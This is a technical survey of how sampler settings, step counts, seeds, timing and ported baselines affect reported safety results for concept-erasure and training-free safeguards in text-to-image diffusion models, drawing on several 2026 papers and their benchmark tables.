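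Higher-order samplers, which combine several predictions to be more accurate, can fail at step lengths where Euler still works. At 15 steps, Wizadwongsa and colleagues found oversaturated, unrealistic patches in images from two higher-order samplers, DPM-Solver++ and PLMS4. A high guidance scale also makes these patches more likely. In a safety test, a detector might miss nudity in a badly distorted image, and the safety method would then get credit for the sampler's failure.

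### What a shared seed holds equal

With Euler or DDIM as it is usually run, the seed determines only the starting noise. A 50-step run and a 16-step run with the same seed then approximate the same path from noise to image and differ only in how closely they follow it. With DDPM, the seed also determines the noise that the sampler adds along the way. A 16-step run adds noise fewer times than a 50-step run, and at different noise levels, so the two runs start from the same noise but follow different paths.

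A safeguard can also change the noise. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), for example, estimates the finished image, pushes the estimate away from its unsafe example images and then adds noise again before sampling continues. Its official code does this differently for different base models. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* compares three versions of this step on FLUX.1-lite-8B with 8 inference steps and a fixed seed:

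| Run | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe images out of 79 | ASR, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.646 | 51 | 0.665 |
| SGF, more fresh noise (Stable Diffusion v1 version) | 0.810 | 64 | 0.632 |
| SGF, less fresh noise (Stable Diffusion 3 version) | 0.722 | 57 | 0.632 |
| SGF, no fresh noise | 0.608 | 48 | 0.660 |

On Ring-A-Bell, SGF appeared to make the model either less safe or slightly safer, depending on the noise version. On MMA-Diffusion, the two versions with fresh noise did better than the one without. The paper's explanation is that a long run has many later steps to absorb the added noise, while an 8-step run has few.

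Two runs with the same seed can also use different random noise for less visible reasons. If a safeguard draws random numbers from the same generator as a DDPM sampler, every later draw in the run changes. If one run makes images one at a time and another makes them in batches of five, the same seed can give an image different starting noise. Giving the safeguard its own generator and each image its own seed prevents both problems.

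One check is to set the safeguard's strength to zero and compare the images with those of the unmodified model. They should be identical, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Larger differences mean that something other than the safety correction differs between the runs.

### Fewer steps produced more unsafe images

Ziv and Sharif tested the effect of step count. They used Euler sampling, which adds no noise after the starting noise, and kept the starting noise the same by sharing seeds. In the first experiment, they generated 200 images from a single suggestive prompt for each model and step count, using the same seeds each time. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to the word "nudity".

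Average similarity fell as the number of steps rose. For FLUX Dev, it fell from 0.261 at 8 steps to 0.239 at 50, and for SD3.5 Turbo, a few-step model, from 0.248 at 1 step to 0.231 at 8. These differences are up to about 9 and 7 percent, but they come from one prompt, and the similarity score does not measure how many images were unsafe.

The second experiment addressed both limits. Ziv and Sharif took 1,000 random prompts from NSFW-56k, a large set of sexually explicit prompts, and ran four models at their default step counts and again at 16 steps, which still gives coherent images. Two of the models had a safety method. SD3.5 Large used ESD, and FLUX Dev used EraseAnything, a fine-tuned erasure method for newer models. The detectors NudeNet and SD-Checker (the safety filter that came with earlier Stable Diffusion releases) scored the images. In the columns marked "@5", a prompt counts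 as unsafe if any of its five images counts as unsafe.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 → 16 | 0.2432 → 0.2492 | 0.5240 → 0.5390 | 0.5416 → 0.5570 | 0.8150 → 0.8370 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 → 16 | 0.2562 → 0.2808 | 0.5570 → 0.5890 | 0.6108 → 0.6122 | 0.8570 → 0.8420 |
| SD3.5 Large + ESD | 28 → 16 | 0.0822 → 0.0862 | 0.2650 → 0.2850 | 0.3888 → 0.4068 | 0.7190 → 0.7140 |
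| FLUX Dev + EraseAnything | 50 → 16 | 0.0816 → 0.1000 | 0.2550 → 0.3080 | 0.4550 → 0.4860 | 0.7630 → 0.7820 |

Fourteen of the 16 metrics rose. The other two, SD-Checker@5 for the unmodified FLUX Dev and for SD3.5 Large with ESD, fell by 15 and 5 prompts out of 1,000. In both cases the share of unsafe images still rose, but those images came from slightly fewer prompts.

The NudeNet rates rose by about 10 percent on average, with increases ranging from 2 percent for SD3.5 Large to 23 percent for FLUX Dev with EraseAnything. The step count was also cut more for the FLUX models (68 percent versus 43 percent), so the table does not show that FLUX is more sensitive to step count. In a smaller test of the two unmodified models with violent prompts and the detector Q16, three of four metrics also rose, and the exception was again an "@5" score for FLUX Dev.

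The experiments do not show why fewer steps make images less safe. They also cover only newer models with Euler sampling, so these effects may be larger or smaller for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPM.

Running two equally effective methods at different step counts can make one look safer than the other. EraseAnything on FLUX Dev has a NudeNet rate of 0.0816 at 50 steps and 0.1000 at 16. At five images for each of 1,000 prompts, that is 408 unsafe images against 500. A paper that ran its own method at 50 steps and an equally effective rival at 16 could therefore report 18 percent fewer unsafe images. With ESD on SD3.5 Large, the same mistake would produce a false advantage of 20 images, or about 5 percent.

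ESD's rate on FLUX Dev at 50 steps is 0.0572, which is 0.0244 lower than EraseAnything's. The false advantage of 0.0184 is about three quarters of that real difference.

Running a safety method and the unmodified model with different settings also distorts results. EraseAnything cut FLUX Dev's NudeNet rate by 68 percent at 50 steps and by 64 percent at 16 steps. Comparing its 16-step result with the unmodified model's 50-step result would give a cut of only 61 percent. Part of the drop from 68 to 61 percent would then come from the unmodified model, which has a higher NudeNet rate at 16 steps.

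### A shorter run gives a safeguard fewer chances to act

Weight edits such as ESD are in force at every step, but a training-free safeguard may act only during part of the sampling process, its intervention window. If the window covers the first share $f$ of a process with $N$ equal steps, the number of steps that fit completely inside it is $fN$ rounded down. SGF's default window is the first 20 percent, and CALM corrects the noise prediction during the first 30 percent:

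| Inference steps | 20% of the steps | Corrections, 20% window | Corrections, 30% window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

In a 4-step run, the first step covers 25 percent of the process and extends past SGF's window. This would explain why SGF's default fails at 4 steps, as the previous section described. The number of corrections depends on the code, however. A program that checks only whether a step starts inside the window would make one correction at 4 steps and two at 8. Researchers should therefore log the corrections during a run instead of calculating them from the percentage.

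The spacing of the noise levels also matters. Four equal steps start at noise levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Many newer models shift their levels toward the noisy end, for example with the formula $3\sigma/(1+2\sigma)$, which turns these four into 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. If the window covers noise levels from 1 to 0.8, the first equal step (1 to 0.75) extends past it, but the first shifted step (1 to 0.9) fits inside, so the safeguard makes one correction. Two runs with the same sampler and step count can therefore differ in how many corrections a safeguard makes.

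Other methods define their windows by a number of steps. SLD's medium configuration starts after 10 warm-up steps, so it acts on 40 steps of a 50-step run, 6 steps of a 16-step run and none of an 8-step run. Anyone who changes the step count has to decide whether the warm-up stays at 10 steps or at 20 percent of the run, and the paper should report which.

Losing one correction can make a safeguard much less effective. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* introduces VESFlow, a safeguard that edits the predicted velocity at every step. In an 8-step run on Ring-A-Bell, VESFlow left 21 unsafe images out of 79. When the researchers skipped only the first correction, it left 46. VESFlow is designed to act most strongly at the start, so most safeguards would probably lose less from skipping one step. But a 20 percent window in an 8-step run contains only one correction.

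Making each correction stronger does not fully compensate for having fewer of them. A single SGF correction would have to be ten times as large to match the total of ten equal corrections, and *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* warns that large single corrections tend to damage the image. When the researchers retuned SGF for the 4-step model, they therefore also extended its window to the whole process.

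The step count can favor one kind of method over another. With more steps, safeguards that rely on many small corrections tended to improve, while VESFlow left more unsafe images. VESFlow stayed ahead at the step counts tested, but its lead at 8 steps is not a guide to the size of its lead at 50.

### Four meanings of "matched"

Two runs can be matched in several ways, and a paper should say which one it uses.

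| What is equal | When it is the right choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inference steps | Comparing mechanisms on one base model with one sampler | Ignores the extra work some methods do at each step |
| Model evaluations | Asking whether a method makes good use of a fixed amount of computation | Leaves out gradients, detectors and other work outside the model |
| Time per image | Choosing a system that has to respond within a set time | Holds only for the hardware and software used |
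| Each system's native settings | Comparing complete systems as users will run them | Cannot show which component caused a difference |

A model evaluation is one pass of the array through the image network. Classifier-free guidance needs two evaluations per step, so a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion v1.4 takes 100. SLD adds a third evaluation per step, which raises the total to 150. In each of the first 15 steps, CALM adds two evaluations for every category of harm detected in the prompt, up to three categories. Its total is 130 for one category and 190 for three.

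If every method were limited to 100 evaluations, SLD could run only 33 steps. This limit is fair for comparing efficiency but poor for testing how well SLD's mechanism works, because the shorter run changes both the base model's behavior and the number of corrections.

The number of model evaluations per step also depends on the base model and the sampler. FLUX Dev has guidance built in and needs only one. Some samplers evaluate the model twice per step, while others reuse an earlier prediction and need only one new evaluation. Evaluation counts also leave out much of the computation in STG, the safeguard that steers with a safety function, because STG computes gradients by working backward through the networks.

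Matching by time can reduce steps further. Park and colleagues measured 5.52 seconds per image for the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, 7.69 for CALM and 17.70 for STG, all at 50 steps. If time grows in proportion to steps, a limit of 5.52 seconds would allow about 36 steps for CALM and 16 for STG. If running fewer steps makes a slower method less safe, that is a real drawback for a service with a strict time limit, but it would distort a test of whether STG's mechanism works.

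When comparing different base models, it is often only sensible to run each at its native settings, since a model trained for 4 steps and one designed for 50 have no natural step count in common. Ziv and Sharif ran each model at its recommended settings in their main tests and caution that the safety scores are directly comparable only within a model family.

### Why times must come from the same hardware

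Park and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* both report how long SAFREE + SGF takes on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPM and 50 steps. The results differ by a third:

| Method | Park and colleagues, seconds per image | *Decoupled Safety Control*, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE + SGF | 7.77 | 5.181 |
| CALM | 7.69 | – |
| SAFREE + DSC | – | 5.096 |

On the evidence of these two papers, CALM and SAFREE + DSC are about equally fast. CALM takes 99 percent as long as SAFREE + SGF, the method both papers include, and SAFREE + DSC takes 98 percent as long. The reported time for SAFREE + DSC is 34 percent lower than for CALM, but the time for SAFREE + SGF is also 33 percent lower in the second paper than in the first.

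Hardware is a likely reason for the gap, but the choice of prompts may also contribute. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports times from one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with ordinary COCO captions, while Park and colleagues timed the methods on harmful prompts. Prompts can affect speed because some safeguards do extra work only when they detect a risk. CALM, for instance, leaves generation unchanged if it finds no unsafe category in the prompt.

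*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* shows how much the time per image can differ between methods at the same number of steps. On one Nvidia A100 with FLUX at 8 steps, the unmodified model took 0.948 seconds per image. VESFlow took 2.164 seconds when it acted on every prompt and 0.958 seconds with a filter that skips prompts it classifies as harmless. STG averaged 3.154 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.491 across 20 prompts, while the other methods varied by about a thousandth of a second. STG's time probably varies because it skips its update when its detector finds no nudity.

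A useful timing table gives separate times for harmful and harmless prompts and includes the unmodified model on the same machine. Ratios to the unmodified model's time are easier to compare between papers than times in seconds. STG took 3.2 times as long as the unmodified model in Park and colleagues' test and 3.3 times as long in the FLUX test, even though the base models, step counts and absolute times differed greatly. The agreement may be partly luck, because the ratio also depends on the prompts.

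### Stating the settings in a paper

A short statement can cover the most important settings. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that they tested all methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with "identical generation settings (50 DDIM steps, guidance scale 7.5)". Their statement omits the seeds, which Park and colleagues include in theirs.

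Each statement supports comparing methods within its own paper, but not comparing scores between the two papers. For the unmodified model on MMA-Diffusion, Park and colleagues report an ASR of 0.962 and Yousaf and colleagues report 0.804. On Ring-A-Bell, the order reverses, and they report 0.797 and 0.981 respectively. The change from DDPM to DDIM alone is unlikely to explain both differences. The prompt sets probably differ as well, since no whole number of images out of 79 gives 0.981.

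Even settings that seem irrelevant to safety can change a result. The FLUX tests in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* used a maximum prompt length of 512 tokens for most methods and 256 for methods that edit the prompt's embedding. Every test prompt was shorter than 256 tokens, yet the unmodified model's attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 0.646 with the first limit and 0.658 with the second. The difference is one image, but it means that the embedding methods need to be compared with the unmodified model at 256 tokens.

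A fuller statement for a comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.4 might read:

> All methods and the unmodified model generated 512 × 512 pixel images using DDIM without added noise, with 50 steps at the same noise levels and a guidance scale of 7.5. They generated five images per prompt, one per batch, with seeds 0 to 4. The safeguard made corrections at steps 1 to 10 and drew its random numbers from a separate generator. At zero strength, it reproduced the unmodified model's images.

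## Comparing methods on fast and newer models

Using the same settings for every method sometimes conflicts with using each method's official settings. Most baselines so far were designed for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with about 50 inference steps. On a model that makes an image in four steps, every method has to run with four steps, and under some official settings, such as SGF's default window, a method then does almost nothing.

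Newer models also lack parts that older methods change. UCE edits the matrices that carry text into the cross-attention layers. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an erasure method for newer models, notes that FLUX has no such layers and therefore applies UCE's edit to the layers where text first enters the network. If an adapted method scores badly, the method may be weak on the new model, or the adaptation may be poor.

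### The same erasure methods on teachers and students

A few-step model usually starts as a copy of a slower model and learns to reproduce that model's results in fewer, larger steps. This training is called distillation, the slower model is the teacher, and the few-step model is the student. Ziv and Sharif tested erasure methods on two teacher-student pairs: SD3.5 Large with its released student, SD3.5 Turbo, and FLUX Dev with a student they trained themselves and named FLUX SCFM, after the distillation technique.

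Ziv and Sharif left FLUX Schnell, a popular few-step model, out of this comparison because its developer has not disclosed its teacher. The teacher may be FLUX Dev, the obvious candidate, or FLUX Pro, the model FLUX Dev comes from, whose weights are not public. The exclusion matters because both students with known teachers are less safe than their teachers, while the unmodified Schnell has a NudeNet rate of 0.2348, slightly below FLUX Dev's 0.2562. They publish Schnell's scores separately, so readers can see what the exclusion changes.

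To adapt the erasure methods to these models, they tried combinations of values for the negative guidance strength and the learning rate (a grid search). They chose the settings that erased the most unsafe content while best preserving image quality. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged on 1,000 explicit prompts, with the reduction from the unmodified model in parentheses.

| Method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
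|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2432 | 0.3232 | 0.2562 | 0.3282 |
| ESD | 0.0822 (66%) | 0.1504 (53%) | 0.0572 (78%) | 0.0842 (74%) |
| EraseAnything | 0.1480 (39%) | 0.2992 (7%) | 0.0816 (68%) | 0.1628 (50%) |
| UCE | 0.1850 (24%) | 0.2254 (30%) | 0.2108 (18%) | 0.2780 (15%) |

Every method leaves more unsafe images on the student than on the teacher, but the students also produce more of them before any method is applied. The share of unsafe images a method removes does not always fall from teacher to student. EraseAnything almost stops working on SD3.5 Turbo, while ESD loses some of its effect there but little on FLUX SCFM. UCE removes a slightly larger share on SD3.5 Turbo than on SD3.5 Large, so its higher unsafe rate on the student comes from the student's higher starting rate, not from weaker erasure.

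The ranking of methods also changes between teacher and student. EraseAnything beats UCE on SD3.5 Large but loses to it on SD3.5 Turbo, so a ranking on the teacher can't replace a test on the student. Because each model ran at its recommended settings, the FLUX teacher used a guidance scale of 3.5 and the student used 5, which may explain part of the gap between them.

### Why erasure weakens after distillation

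Ziv and Sharif first checked whether distillation and erasure push the weights in opposite directions. They computed the weight changes each kind of training would make and found them nearly perpendicular, with average cosine similarities between −0.016 and 0.011, so a direct conflict is unlikely.

Ziv and Sharif also found that strongly distilled models are more sensitive to small disturbances. When they slightly changed the weights at random, the predictions of SD3.5 Turbo changed 2.3 times as much as those of SD3.5 Large, and those of FLUX Schnell changed 4.4 times as much as those of FLUX Dev. An erasure edit also changes the weights, so its effects on such models may be less predictable.

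The other difference concerns the direction that ESD uses to recognize a concept. This direction is the difference between the model's predictions for the concept's name and for an empty prompt:

$$\delta = v(z, c) - v(z, \varnothing)$$

Turbo and Schnell learn to imitate a teacher that already uses guidance. Their prediction for a prompt is therefore roughly the teacher's guided prediction,

$$v(z,c) \approx v^*(z,\varnothing) + \omega\,[v^*(z,c) - v^*(z,\varnothing)]$$

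where the star marks the teacher and $\omega$ is the guidance scale used in distillation. If the student's prediction for an empty prompt stayed the same as the teacher's, $\delta$ would simply be $\omega$ times as long as the teacher's. But distillation does not train that prediction directly, and it drifts as the shared weights change. The direction then rotates as well as growing longer. For the concept "nudity", its cosine similarity with the direction in the full-step model was 0.30 for SD3.5 Turbo, 0.07 for FLUX Schnell and 0.64 for the more lightly distilled FLUX SCFM.

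The explanation is incomplete, as Ziv and Sharif acknowledge. FLUX SCFM is about as sensitive to disturbances as its teacher, yet EraseAnything is clearly weaker on FLUX SCFM. They also trained EraseAnything with a guidance scale of 1, which shortens $\delta$. This made erasure worse, raising the NudeNet rate on FLUX SCFM from 0.1628 to 0.2634. The extra length of $\delta$ alone therefore does not seem to be the problem.

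Results for Ziv and Sharif's own method, DICE, suggest that much of ESD's weakness on student models comes from how it trains them. DICE keeps ESD's target but trains on evenly spread noise levels, penalizes departures from the original student and adds a term that reduces attention to the concept's name. On SD3.5 Turbo, DICE lowered the NudeNet rate to 0.0324, compared with 0.1504 for ESD. When Ziv and Sharif replaced the penalty with the usual training target for such models, the rate rose to 0.1254.

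A results table should name the model on which each edit was trained, because this choice also affects safety. With EraseAnything, the student came closer to the erased teacher's safety when the edit was trained on the teacher and then copied over than when it was trained on the student directly.

### Retuning rivals for eight and four steps

Training-free safeguards have fewer steps in which to act on a fast model. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, which introduces VESFlow, describes in detail how it adapts rival methods to this constraint. It uses FLUX.1-lite-8B with 8 steps and a 4-step student of that model, which the paper calls MeanFlow after the technique used to train it.

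For SGF and STG, they tried both the original window and the whole sampling process. On MeanFlow, the original windows changed almost nothing, so they used the whole process. They also tried four strengths for SGF (0.01 to 0.3) and three for STG (0.1 to 1). For VESFlow, they tried five strengths and two values of a cap described below. That makes 10 combinations for VESFlow, up to 8 for SGF and up to 6 for STG, so the tuning was fairly even among these three.

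The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each method. DVE is a training-free safeguard that steers images from an unwanted concept toward a chosen harmless one. For the other methods, the researchers report settings that preserved image quality.

| Method | FLUX, Ring-A-Bell nudity | FLUX, MMA-Diffusion | FLUX, Ring-A-Bell violence | MeanFlow, Ring-A-Bell nudity | MeanFlow, MMA-Diffusion | MeanFlow, Ring-A-Bell violence |
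|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | 0.665 | 0.824 | 0.709 | 0.417 | 0.808 |
| EraseAnything | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.824 | 0.570 | 0.250 | 0.460 |
| UCE | 0.646 | 0.557 | 0.728 | 0.620 | 0.348 | 0.664 |
| ESD | 0.595 | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.671 | 0.287 | 0.484 |
| DVE | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.688 |
| STG | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.488 | 0.671 | 0.403 | 0.760 |
| SGF | 0.722 | 0.632 | 0.884 | 0.658 | 0.330 | 0.760 |
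| VESFlow | 0.266 | 0.052 | 0.428 | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.496 |

VESFlow has the lowest ASR in all four nudity tests but not in either violence test, where DVE and ESD do better on FLUX, and EraseAnything and ESD do slightly better on MeanFlow. The researchers tuned VESFlow for nudity and reused its settings for violence, so separate tuning might have improved its violence scores.

The SGF port based on the official code for Stable Diffusion 3 has an ASR of 0.722 on FLUX, against 0.646 for the unmodified model, which makes SGF look harmful. The noise-free port described earlier scored 0.608, so whether SGF appears to help depends on the choice between official and adapted settings.

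DVE's settings raise the opposite concern. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which introduced the method, used a strength of 3 with 28 steps on FLUX Dev, while the VESFlow researchers used 1.5 on FLUX. At 1.5, DVE's images for the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts scored 0.220 on HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences that also reflects how well an image fits its prompt. That is close to the 0.218 for unrelated COCO images paired with the same prompts, and below the unmodified model's 0.261. Lowering the strength to 1 brought DVE's score up to 0.261 but raised its ASR from 0.291 to 0.418. DVE's good safety score in the table therefore comes partly from producing images that don't fit the prompt.

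VESFlow also depends heavily on its first step. Skipping the first correction more than doubled its count of unsafe images on FLUX, as the previous section reported, and raised it from 12 to 21 on MeanFlow. The first step matters so much because VESFlow multiplies each correction by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ falls from 1 to 0 during sampling. This factor is infinite at the start, so the researchers cap it. With their FLUX settings and eight equal steps, the factor would be 50 at the first step and about 6.5 at the second. A port that started one step late would lose the strongest correction and make VESFlow look mediocre.

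### Moving safeguards to four newer models

To test whether their safeguard CALM works beyond Stable Diffusion v1.4, Park and colleagues ran it on SDXL, FLUX.1, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2 with each model's native sampling settings. They wrote their own ports of SLD and SAFREE. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe images from the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, calculated from the ASR, followed by the CLIP score on the same prompts.

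| Method | SDXL | FLUX.1 | SANA1.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 0.282 | 58 / 0.311 | 31 / 0.324 | 49 / 0.268 |
| SLD | 56 / 0.276 | 51 / 0.269 | 30 / 0.275 | 44 / 0.268 |
| SAFREE | 24 / 0.273 | 57 / 0.261 | 22 / 0.278 | 26 / 0.194 |
| CALM | 19 / 0.275 | 34 / 0.286 | 13 / 0.296 | 15 / 0.264 |

CALM leaves the fewest unsafe images on all four models, though it is much less effective on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where it left 6. SLD barely changes the count on SDXL and SANA1.5, and SAFREE barely changes it on FLUX.1. Park and colleagues call the test preliminary and give no search ranges for SLD or SAFREE, so the results for these ports don't establish how well the two methods could do.

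### A weak method or a poor port?

When a safeguard barely changes the ASR, it helps to check whether it changed the images. SAFREE clearly changed them on FLUX.1, where the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.261 but the number of unsafe images fell by only one. VESFlow reports the same pattern on FLUX.1-lite-8B, where SAFREE reduced the number of unsafe images from 52 to 51 and the CLIP score on harmless captions from 0.260 to 0.245. Jaehong Yoon, the first author of the SAFREE paper, is also an author of the VESFlow paper, so a simple mistake in its port of SAFREE is less likely.

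The text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, may explain SAFREE's results on FLUX. SAFREE looks for individual unsafe tokens, which suits the CLIP encoder in older models. FLUX relies mainly on T5, a language model that spreads a word's meaning across the whole prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, which combines both encoders, Yoon and colleagues' own port of SAFREE reduced the number of unsafe images from 51 to 34. The encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because SAFREE also reduced the count from 56 to 45 on MeanFlow with T5. Still, the evidence points to a real weakness of SAFREE on FLUX.

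SLD's failure on SDXL is harder to interpret because SDXL uses CLIP encoders and ordinary guidance, so SLD's formula should carry over with little change. Park and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 resembled those of SLD's medium configuration, and a similarly mild setting could explain the SDXL result. Running the strong and max configurations would test this. FLUX.1 does not normally make the separate empty-prompt prediction that SLD's formula needs, so a port has to add one or change the formula. Park and colleagues do not describe what they did.

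Testing another concept can also help explain why a method fails. In the 8-step FLUX test, STG had no useful effect on nudity but lowered the ASR for violence from 0.824 to 0.488, so its basic correction method worked. STG skips the correction when its built-in detector finds no nudity, and the detector probably performs poorly on unfinished images. A better detector might fix this.

A port can also make a method look better than it is. SAFREE nearly halved the number of unsafe images on OmniGen2, but it also lowered the CLIP score from 0.268 to 0.194, a far larger drop than with SLD or CALM. Some of SAFREE's images may have passed the detector because they were damaged or unrelated to the prompt. Looking at a sample would quickly show whether this happened.

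ESD shows how much results can differ between ports on related models. All of these results are for Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts:

| Test | Base model | How the group set up ESD | Unsafe rate, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX Dev | Own version, 500 updates | 0.639 → 0.621 | 3% |
| *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* | FLUX.1-lite-8B, 8 steps | Official FLUX defaults, 1,000 updates | 0.646 → 0.595 | 8% |
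| Ziv and Sharif | FLUX Schnell, 4 steps | Grid search | 0.847 → 0.704 | 17% |
| Ziv and Sharif | FLUX SCFM, 4 steps | Grid search | 0.838 → 0.415 | 50% |

Grebe and colleagues' port of ESD was not broken, since it reduced the unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion by about half, but their evidence alone makes ESD seem nearly useless on FLUX. Ziv and Sharif's version removed half of the unsafe images even on a few-step student model, and 78 percent on FLUX Dev with ordinary explicit prompts. A likely reason for the difference is that Ziv and Sharif searched over two settings, while Grebe and colleagues varied only the number of updates. But the base models, the detector thresholds (0.2 for Ziv and Sharif, 0.6 for Grebe and colleagues) and probably the selection of prompts differ too. Running both versions of ESD on FLUX Dev with the same prompts would show how much the tuning matters.

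Groups even disagree about whether a method can be ported to a newer model. Grebe and colleagues left UCE out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium because the model mixes two kinds of text embedding before the layers that UCE would edit. But Ziv and Sharif applied UCE to SD3.5 Large, where it reduced the NudeNet rate by 24 percent. A blank row in a table may therefore mean only that one group found no way to port the method, even if a way exists.

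Papers also reuse each other's ports. Grebe and colleagues followed the EraseAnything paper in choosing which layers to train for ESD. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also follows it for ESD, and the DVE researchers adapted some baselines with code from the EraseAnything repository. Many published ESD scores on FLUX therefore depend on choices made by the developers of a competing method. Those choices may be good, but because these papers share them, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

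### What to report about a port

A reader can usually tell a weak method from a poor port if the paper includes:

- **Default and tuned results side by side.** If the default fails and the tuned version works, the default settings were the problem. If both fail, the case against the method is stronger.
- **The values tried and the value chosen, for every method.** If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the search probably stopped too early.
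- **The prompts and the rule used to choose.** Choosing settings on the test prompts favors methods with more settings to adjust.
- **The ASR and image quality at several strengths.** A working method should usually block more as its strength rises. If the images change but the ASR stays flat, the method is acting on the wrong thing.
- **A check on the original base model.** The ported code should reproduce the official code's images on Stable Diffusion v1.4 before anyone runs it on a newer model.

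None of the comparisons above includes all of this. The VESFlow paper gives the search ranges for SGF and STG but not the chosen strengths, and it does not mention a separate set of prompts for tuning. It reports results at eight strengths for VESFlow, two for DVE and one for each of the other methods. Ziv and Sharif name the two settings they searched but not the values they tried.

The missing runs would take little time for a training-free safeguard on a fast model. SGF took 0.961 seconds per image in the 8-step FLUX test, so trying all eight combinations of window and strength on 79 prompts would take about 10 minutes on the same graphics processor.

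## Giving every method the same unsafe reference images

Some training-free safeguards need a set of example images to steer away from, called an unsafe reference set or negation set. Two groups can run the same code with the same sampler and number of steps and still get different results if they supply different images.

### How Safe Denoiser uses example images

Kim and colleagues' Safe Denoiser illustrates how a safeguard uses the reference images in its calculation. In theory, the model's estimate of the finished image at each step is an average of all the clean images that could have led to the current noisy array, with more weight on the more likely ones. A function that returns this average is called a denoiser.

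Suppose every possible image is either safe or unsafe, and let $p$ be the probability that the current array comes from an unsafe one. The ordinary average is then a mixture of a safe average and an unsafe average:

$$E_{\text{data}} = (1-p)\,E_{\text{safe}} + p\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives the theorem behind the method:

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \beta^*\,(E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

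The safe denoiser moves the ordinary estimate away from the unsafe average. The weight $\beta^*$ is the odds that the image is unsafe, so it is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.2 and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. In a two-dimensional demonstration, Kim and colleagues found that halving this weight left some samples in the unsafe region, while doubling it also drove samples out of the safe area around that region.

Nobody can compute $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ or $\beta^*$ exactly for a real image model, so the method estimates both from $N$ reference images $x^{(n)}$:

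$$\hat E_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{n} \frac{k_n}{\sum_m k_m}\,x^{(n)}, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n} k_n$$

The unsafe average becomes an average of the reference images weighted by $k_n$, which measures how close image $n$ is to the image in progress. In the theory, $k_n$ is the probability density of reaching the image in progress by adding noise to image $n$. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), which introduced SGF, describes a simpler version for practical use, $k_n = \exp(-d_n^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d_n$ is the distance between the reference image and the current estimate of the finished image. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance.

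Computing the exact odds would also require a comparison with all safe images, which for Stable Diffusion means billions of training images. Kim and colleagues replace that part with a tuned constant, $\eta$. The theorem guarantees safe samples only for the exact quantities, so in practice safety depends on the tuning and on how well the reference images represent unsafe content.

In Kim and colleagues' text-to-image tests, Safe Denoiser applies its correction only in the first 22 percent of the noise schedule, about 11 steps of a 50-step run. When it runs on top of SLD or SAFREE, it also turns the correction off whenever $\hat\beta$ falls below a set threshold.

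### A worked example with two images

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the current estimate is (0, 0), and $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are both 1. Reference image A is (1, 0). Its distance from the estimate is 1, so its closeness is $\exp(-0.5) = 0.61$. Reference image B is (0, 2). Its distance is 2, so its closeness is $\exp(-2) = 0.14$. A therefore gets 82 percent of the weight. The table shows the correction for this set and two others, where image C is (0, −1).

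| Reference set | Weights | Unsafe average | $\hat\beta$ | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82, 0.18 | (0.82, 0.36) | 0.37 | (−0.30, −0.14) |
| A and C | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.61 | (−0.30, +0.30) |
| A only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.61 | (−0.61, 0) |

Replacing B with C reverses the push on the second number. Removing B doubles the push away from A, because $\hat\beta$ averages closeness over the whole set. For the same reason, adding two very distant images to A and B would halve the correction without changing its direction. A value of $\eta$ tuned for one set may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

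The same reference images can have different effects depending on $\sigma$. Kim and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1.0 when they added Safe Denoiser to SLD and to 3.15 when they added it to SAFREE. Raising $\sigma$ from 1.0 to 3.15 would change the weights of A and B from 82 and 18 percent to 54 and 46 percent.

### How Kim and colleagues built their two sets

For the nudity tests, Kim and colleagues used images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had generated from I2P prompts. They kept the 515 images that NudeNet gave a nude probability above 0.6. For the test on seven categories of harm, they wanted to use images for all 4,703 I2P prompts, but they only had enough computing resources for 3,000, which they picked at random.

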